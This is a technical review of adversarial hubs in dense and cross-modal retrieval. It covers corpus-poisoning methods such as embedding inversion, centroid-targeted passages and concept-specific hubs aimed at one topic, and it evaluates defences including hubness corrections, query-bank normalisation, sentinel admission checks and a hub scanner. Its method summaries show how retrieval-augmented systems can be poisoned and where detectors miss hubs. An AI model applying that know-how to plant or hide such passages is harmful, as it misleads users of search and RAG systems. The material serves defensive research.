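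A passage can enter the top results even when it is an imperfect match for its target vector. In *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), passages had an average cosine of only 0.771 with their target vectors but still scored high enough to enter the top results for 92% of the targets. The collection held 100,000 documents, and the score needed would probably be higher in a collection the size of MS MARCO.

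Passage length limits the match too, as a rough count shows. Encoders based on BERT have a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so there are about 10¹⁴³ sequences of 32 tokens. Suppose that each of these N sequences had its own random direction in d dimensions. The closest one to a given target would then have a cosine of about

√(1 − N^(−2/(d−1)))

This estimate is 0.69 for BGE-large, which has 1,024 dimensions, and 0.97 for 100 tokens and 768 dimensions. Pathak and Sharma's passages exceeded 0.69 because real embeddings are concentrated in part of the space, and their targets were in the same part. The estimate still suggests that limiting passage length would make it harder for an attacker to reach an unusual position.

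### Turning a centroid back into text

The attacks above start with some text and adjust it until its embedding is close to the target. Another approach is to generate text from the target embedding. Vec2Text, a method from 2023, trains a language model to reconstruct a text from its embedding. It was developed to show that stored embeddings can leak private text, but an attacker can also use it to write text for an embedding they have chosen.

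*Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (2025) summarises how this works as an attack. The attacker trains a Vec2Text model for the target encoder, calculates the vectors closest to a set of training queries, and has the model write a passage for each vector. Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024) reported preliminary results for the attack in *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*. In the follow-up, *Does Vec2Text Pose a New Corpus Poisoning Threat?*, Zhuang, Koopman and Zuccon (2024) describe two advantages over earlier attacks: the attacker doesn't need the encoder's weights, and a trained model can write many passages quickly. They conclude that the threat can be serious "under certain conditions".

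One likely condition is that the targets resemble the texts the model was trained on. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) retested Vec2Text's reconstructions using BLEU, which scores how much two texts' word sequences overlap, from 0 to 100. The score was 58.1 for Quora questions, which average 16 tokens, and 8.6 for a biomedical collection whose texts average 127 tokens. The original study reported 59.6 and 22.8.

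An attacker needs only an embedding in the right place, not the exact wording, so an attack can succeed despite a low BLEU score. The greater difficulty is that Vec2Text is trained on the embeddings of real texts, and hardly any of those are near the centre of a collection. Given a centroid, it may produce an ordinary-looking passage whose embedding is away from the centroid, among those of ordinary passages.

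Vec2Text needs a separate model for each encoder, and training each model requires embedding many texts. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method designed to avoid both requirements. Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that progress in embedding inversion could make attacks like theirs more efficient.

Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, start from a real document instead of a centroid. Their method changes almost all of the document's wording while keeping its embedding close to the original. It takes less than two minutes per document and needs no sample queries. They choose the most central documents in the collection, hypothesizing that these affect the results of many queries.

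Targeting an existing document's embedding solves the problem of finding text for the target, because the document's own text already produces that embedding. It also limits the attack's reach, because a passage that imitates a document will probably appear for roughly the same queries as that document. A planted vector would reach the most queries from the empty centre, and even the most central documents usually lie well outside it.

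## Are adversarial hubs the same thing as natural hubs?

A vector planted at the empty centre of a collection attracts queries for the same geometric reason as an ordinary passage that happens to lie near that centre. If adversarial and natural hubs are the same phenomenon, methods that reduce natural hubness should also stop attacks, and detectors built to find adversarial hubs should also flag natural ones. Researchers have tested both predictions and found that each holds only partly.

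### Corrections for natural hubs

*Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides hubness corrections into centring and scaling. Centring removes the advantage of a central position, and it sharply weakened the Black-Hole attack. Scaling leaves the vectors unchanged and adjusts each similarity according to how close the item is to everything else.

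Scaling exploits an asymmetry. A hub is among the nearest neighbours of thousands of items, but only a few of them can be among its own nearest neighbours. Local scaling reduces this asymmetry by adjusting each distance for how densely the data are packed around the two items. Mutual proximity compares the pair with the whole collection instead. For items x and t in a collection of n,

MP(x, t) = (number of items farther from x than t is, and also farther from t than x is) / n

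Suppose a song's nearest neighbour in a collection of 5,000 songs is a hub, and 1,000 other songs are closer to the hub than the first song is. Those 1,000 songs fail the second condition, so the pair's mutual proximity is at most 0.8. Two songs that are each other's nearest neighbours have a mutual proximity of almost 1.

Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (*Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks*, 2022) tested this correction on 5,000 songs from an Austrian music site that recommends the five songs most similar to the current one. They called a song a hub if it appeared on at least 25 recommendation lists, five times the average. Mutual proximity reduced the number of natural hubs from 202 to 3, and the largest number of lists any song appeared on from 393 to 35.

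The same correction, mutual proximity, stopped most attacks. The attacker adds noise to a song until the recommender scores it as similar to an existing hub. This turned 44.1% of the songs into hubs on the unprotected system. With mutual proximity, three versions of the attack designed around the defence succeeded for 0.4%, 2.5% and 5.7% of songs, and the most successful version added much more noise.

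This is good evidence that the same remedy can work on both kinds of hub, but the attack was mild. It copied natural hubs, and the songs it promoted appeared on about 42 lists on average, far fewer than the strongest natural hub. Hoedt and colleagues also did not test an attack aimed at fans of one kind of music.

### Query-bank normalisation on small numbers

Search across modalities usually relies on a scaling method that needs only a sample of queries. In query-bank normalisation, the operator keeps a bank of reference queries and lowers the score of any item that matches them too well. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, compared several formulas for this. One of the most effective, the inverted softmax, divides the exponential of an item's score by the sum of its exponentials over the bank. Pan and colleagues show that it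 produces the same ranking as subtracting a penalty from each score:

corrected score = s(q, x) − (1/β) ln Σ_b exp(β s(b, x))

Here s(q, x) is the similarity between query q and item x, and the sum runs over the reference queries b. The constant β is usually set to 20 by Bogolin and colleagues. The penalty is at least as large as the item's highest similarity to any reference query, and it grows as more reference queries match the item.

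Suppose someone searches for a photograph of a train, and the bank holds four queries, none about trains. An attacker has planted a universal hub, made to match queries of every kind, and a train hub, made to match only queries about trains.

| Item | Score with the query | Score with each reference query | Penalty | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train hub | 0.45 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Universal hub | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.47 | −0.07 |
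| Correct photograph | 0.35 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The correction moves the universal hub from second place to last but leaves the train hub in first place. Suppose the operator then swaps one reference query for another query about trains. The train hub has a similarity of 0.45 to the new query, and the correct photograph, which shows a different sort of train, has 0.20. The hub's corrected score falls to 0.00 and the photograph's to 0.15, so the photograph comes first.

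A poor choice of bank can also make ordinary search worse. In a video search test, the correct video came first for 14.9% of queries without correction. The inverted softmax raised this to 17.1% with 5,000 reference queries from the same dataset, but lowered it to 11.6% with 5,000 descriptions of film scenes. The film descriptions retrieved only a small subset of the videos, so they were of little use for finding hubs.

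To prevent such damage, Bogolin and colleagues apply the correction to a query only if its top-ranked item also ranked first for at least one reference query. With this rule, the film descriptions did no harm (14.9%), and the better bank still gave 17.0%. The same method reduced the skewness of natural hubs on MS COCO from 0.56 to 0.16. In the train example, however, the rule would switch the correction off, because the train hub did not rank first for any of the original reference queries.

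### Universal and concept-specific hubs under the same correction

Zhang and colleagues tested this version of query-bank normalisation against their altered images, using ImageBind and the 25,000 MS COCO captions. They made universal hubs and two kinds of concept-specific hub, one targeting captions that contain a given word and the other targeting one of 1,000 clusters of similar captions. The table gives the percentage of captions for which the hub ranked first or in the top ten.

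| Hub and captions | First, uncorrected | First, corrected | Top 10, uncorrected | Top 10, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal hub, all captions | 85.1 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 12.2 |
| Word hub, target captions | 28.6 | 22.9 | 61.7 | 53.6 |
| Cluster hub, target captions | 100.0 | 95.3 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Cluster hub, other captions | 8.6 | 0.1 | 18.4 | 7.6 |

The first prediction holds almost perfectly for universal hubs. The correction moved the hub's median rank from 1 to about 700. The correct photograph then came first for 49.7% of captions, slightly more often than in a clean collection without the correction.

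An average cluster has 25 captions, but before the correction, a cluster hub also ranked first for 8.6% of the captions outside its target cluster. That is more than 2,000 captions, about 20 times as many as for the strongest natural hub. The correction eliminated nearly all of these outside matches but barely changed how often the hub ranked first for its target captions.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the reference queries, since the captions that a concept-specific hub targets are very different from the typical queries in the bank. The number of matching reference queries also matters. By the formula, if 25,000 reference queries are all equally similar to an item, the penalty exceeds that similarity by 0.51, compared with only 0.16 for 25 queries. Even a bank that mirrors the real queries would therefore penalise a cluster hub much less than a universal one. The operator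 would need plenty of reference queries on every subject that an attacker might choose.

The full correction also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to compare each new item with the whole bank. If the operator runs it only occasionally, a newly planted hub goes uncorrected until the next run. A variant that uses a small part of the bank is more than 100 times faster, but it still let the universal hub reach the top ten for 45.2% of captions.

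### Filters tested on the Black-Hole attack

The choice of reference points had the same effect on the filter that Li and colleagues tested against Black-Hole vectors. The filter uses a small sample of stored vectors from every cluster as queries and counts how often each vector appears in the results. It deletes any vector whose count is more than twice the median among vectors that appear at least once. The table shows the percentage of top-ten results that were planted vectors before and after filtering.

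| Collection | Built from stored passages, before | After | Built from public queries, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 7.1 | 93.4 | 91.9 |
| MS MARCO | 54.9 | 1.5 | 39.0 | 17.4 |
| Natural Questions | 52.9 | 1.6 | 81.5 | 68.1 |

The filter misses many vectors built from queries because its sample comes from the passages' side of the gap between queries and passages. A sample of real queries should catch more of them, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

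Retrieval recall stayed between 94.5% and 96.3% after filtering. The lost results probably include natural hubs, since the filter is based only on how often a vector appears. With a fast approximate index, the filter's search takes about 1 to 17 seconds, so an operator could run it routinely.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap with SeCon-RAG, a defence that deletes vectors too close to the centre of a cluster. On HotpotQA, it flagged 98.3% of the planted vectors built from stored passages and 13.5% of those built from queries. Another defence, TrustRAG, splits each query's ten results into two groups and flags the more tightly packed one. It flagged 73.7% and 58.3% respectively, a smaller gap, probably because it detects planted vectors by how nearly they copy one another rather than by their position. TrustRAG works only on results the retriever has returned, so when planted vectors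 fill most of the list, removing them leaves few genuine passages.

### Counting how many queries an item captures

An operator can estimate k-occurrence from a sample of queries, because a strong hub appears on many lists and so soon turns up in the sample. Dong, Zeng and colleagues calculate the sample size needed in *On Finding Hubs in High Dimensions with Sampling*. If the strongest hub is the nearest neighbour of a share p of n points, and ordinary items are nearest neighbours of very few, about 2 ln(n)/p sampled points are enough to include the hub among the candidates with high probability.

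For a million points, this comes to about 140 samples for a hub that captures 20% of them and about 28,000 for one that captures 0.1%. A concept-specific hub that captures every query about its subject still requires about 28,000 samples if that subject accounts for only 0.1% of queries. Sampling only queries about the subject raises p to 1, so 28 samples are enough.

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala et al., 2026) describes an open-source scanner from Cisco that counts hits in this way. The scanner gives more weight to hits near the top of a list and measures how far each item's total is above the median. It also measures how widely the hits are spread over clusters of queries, from 0 if they all come from one cluster to 1 if they are spread evenly over all of them.

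They tested the scanner on two image collections and one text collection of about 5,000 items each. In each image collection, nine of the ten planted universal hubs were among the ten highest-scoring items, and all ten were in the top 20. In the text collection, the five planted hubs had the five highest scores. The planted items were optimised vectors rather than real images or text, and the attack was not designed to evade the scanner.

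Habler and colleagues ran the scanner on a million MS MARCO passages with no planted hubs to see how natural hubs score. The top 0.1% of passages scored above 5.0 but none reached 10, while the planted hubs in the earlier tests scored between 13 and 17. This suggests that an operator can tell adversarial hubs from natural ones by their higher scores. The comparison is weak, though, because the planted hubs came from much smaller collections, mostly of images.

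### Checking documents before admission

A scanner finds a hub only after the hub has entered the collection. Pathak and Sharma instead check each document before it becomes searchable. They keep a fixed set of M sentinel queries, and for each one they record its entry threshold τⱼ. A new document d gets the score

h(d) = (number of sentinel queries qⱼ for which s(d, qⱼ) > τⱼ) / M

which is the share of sentinels whose top ten the document would enter. The system holds back any document with a score above a fixed limit. On BGE-large, the check added about 3% to the time needed to add a document.

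They tested it on 100,000 financial and biomedical documents with 5,571 sentinels, none of which overlapped with the attacker's queries. They set the limit at 0.07% of the sentinels, or about four, so that it would flag 1% of a separate set of ordinary documents. The check caught all 24 universal hubs and flagged genuine documents at the following rates.

| Genuine documents | Number tested | Flagged |
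|---|---|---|
| Natural hubs (top 1% by k-occurrence) | 1,000 | 86.2% |
| Definitions and overviews | 1,500 | 1.1% |
| Random documents | 2,000 | 1.2% |
| Simple English Wikipedia passages | 1,500 | 0.0% |

An overview of a subject seems to match queries about that subject and few others, so generality alone evidently doesn't make a document a hub.

The second prediction, that detectors will confuse the two kinds of hub, looks right at this limit. The check flags only 1.2% of random documents, which is consistent with the prediction because natural hubs make up just 1% of the collection. If the check flags 86% of them, they account for roughly 0.9 of the 1.2 percentage points. So the check rarely flags an ordinary document, and most of the documents it does flag are natural hubs. On a second collection, drawn from general web and encyclopedia text, it flagged 94% of natural hubs.

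Pathak and Sharma conclude that the count alone can't separate natural from adversarial hubs, and that an operator has to check where a flagged document came from. Their scores suggest that this conclusion is too strong. The median natural hub entered the lists of about six sentinels, and 99% of natural hubs entered about 16 or fewer. In the attack setting they chose in advance for their main test, concept-specific hubs captured 6.6% of queries on average, equivalent to about 370 sentinels. A limit of 0.3% of sentinels would admit nearly all the natural hubs and should still stop a hub of that size, though it would miss more of the weaker ones.

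The 86% figure is also partly a result of the test's design. Pathak and Sharma identified natural hubs by counting how often each document appeared in the results for all the queries, and about half of those queries were also sentinels.

### Why a topic hub is usually visible globally

A hub that appears only in results for one topic should be hard to detect with a global count. Pathak and Sharma searched for such hubs with an objective that rewards retrieval for queries on the target topic and penalises retrieval for other queries. The table shows what happened as they increased the penalty.

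| Weight of the penalty | All queries reached | Target topic reached | Hubs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1% | 93% | 100% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 59% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 25% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 7% | 35.5% |

The attacker could hide a hub from the global check only by giving up most of the hub's effect on the topic. Pathak and Sharma attribute this to the alignment they measured between each topic's query centre and the centre of all queries. They also tried a separate check for each topic, but it caught none of the effective hubs that the global check had missed.

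These attacks planted vectors directly. When Pathak and Sharma instead created actual 32-token passages, the global check caught an average of 91% of them over five runs (range 79% to 100%). The topic-level check caught 85%.

The comparison of five encoders fits their explanation less well. The table lists the average cosine similarity between a topic's centre and the overall centre, the share of concept-specific hubs that the global check caught, and the share of definitions and overviews that the topic-level check wrongly flagged.

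| Encoder | Topic centre to overall centre | Hubs caught, global check | False alarms, topic-level check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.47 | 100% | 33% |
| BGE base | 0.85 | 100% | 0% |
| BGE large | 0.86 | 100% | 0% |
| GTE large | 0.95 | 100% | 0% |
| E5 large | 0.96 | 58% | 0% |

The global check caught all the topic hubs on MiniLM, where the topics are least aligned, but missed 42% of them on E5, where the topics are most aligned. The topic-level check did no better on E5. Pathak and Sharma report this as a limitation and don't explain it. If alignment were enough to make topic hubs visible, they should have been easiest to catch on E5 and hardest on MiniLM. Alignment may contribute to their visibility, but it clearly doesn't guarantee it.

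Their other exception is an isolated subject with few queries. In the COVID-19 part of the collection, a hub could capture its topic and escape both checks. Pathak and Sharma suggest that such a subject is less aligned with the overall centre, but a shortage of sentinels could matter just as much. Only 50 queries concerned COVID-19, so an even split would leave about 25 as sentinels. A hub that reached a fifth of those would gain only five hits, one above the limit of four. The topic-level check did even worse here, because genuine documents in a narrow field also match many of its queries.

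### Cisco's case for scanning one topic at a time

Habler and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about topics. They planted ten concept-specific hubs alongside 15 harmless hubs that matched queries of every kind, and let the operator review only the ten highest-scoring items. A global scan found none of the concept-specific hubs, while a scan using only queries from the target topic found all ten.

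The global scan missed these hubs because the operator could review only ten items, and the harmless hubs scored higher. A concept-specific hub still outscored another item chosen at random 99.5% of the time. If the collection had about 5,000 items, like the others in the study, around 25 items would have ranked above a typical concept-specific hub. An operator who reviewed 40 items might have found most of the concept-specific hubs.

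Pathak and Sharma's check does not have this problem, because it compares each document with a fixed limit, so a stronger hub elsewhere can't keep a weaker one from being flagged. When they ran Cisco's detector on their own collection, it found every planted hub with or without topic-level scanning. Both studies therefore indicate that a topic hub usually has an unusual global count. Scanning by topic helps an operator who can review only a few items, or whose sample includes few queries on the subject.

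### Position, relevance and targeting

A universal hub is best understood as an extreme natural hub. Both are retrieved often because they sit near the centre, and an attacker can place an item closer to the centre than ordinary items are. The two kinds of hub differ in k-occurrence only by degree, and the universal hub's isn't always higher, as the music recommender shows. The corrections that work on natural hubs also work on universal ones.

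Relevance distinguishes adversarial hubs from natural ones more reliably than the number of queries they match does. In the bird-photograph test, Zhang and colleagues found natural hubs that came first for up to 100 photographs, of which about 28 on average were of the right species. An attacker chooses the content of an adversarial hub without regard to the queries, so it is irrelevant to almost every query that retrieves it. Neither the corrections nor the counts measure relevance, because they use only similarities.

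If an attacker has written vectors directly into the database, the operator can also detect them by embedding the stored texts again with the same model. A natural hub returns to its old position, but a planted vector disappears because its text never produced it. Li and colleagues accept that re-embedding with a new model would remove their planted vectors, but consider it too expensive to do often. Re-embedding with the current model would not remove a planted passage whose text does produce a central embedding.

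Concept-specific hubs are the least like natural ones. On Cisco's scale of how widely an item's hits are spread over query clusters, universal hubs scored 0.92 and concept-specific hubs 0.06. Some concept-specific hubs may not qualify as hubs when k-occurrence is measured over all queries. In Zhang and colleagues' test, after query-bank normalisation, a typical hub aimed at one cluster ranked first for about 24 captions in that cluster and roughly 25 outside it. That total is about half the strongest natural hub's in the uncorrected collection, so the hub might not stand out in a count over all captions.
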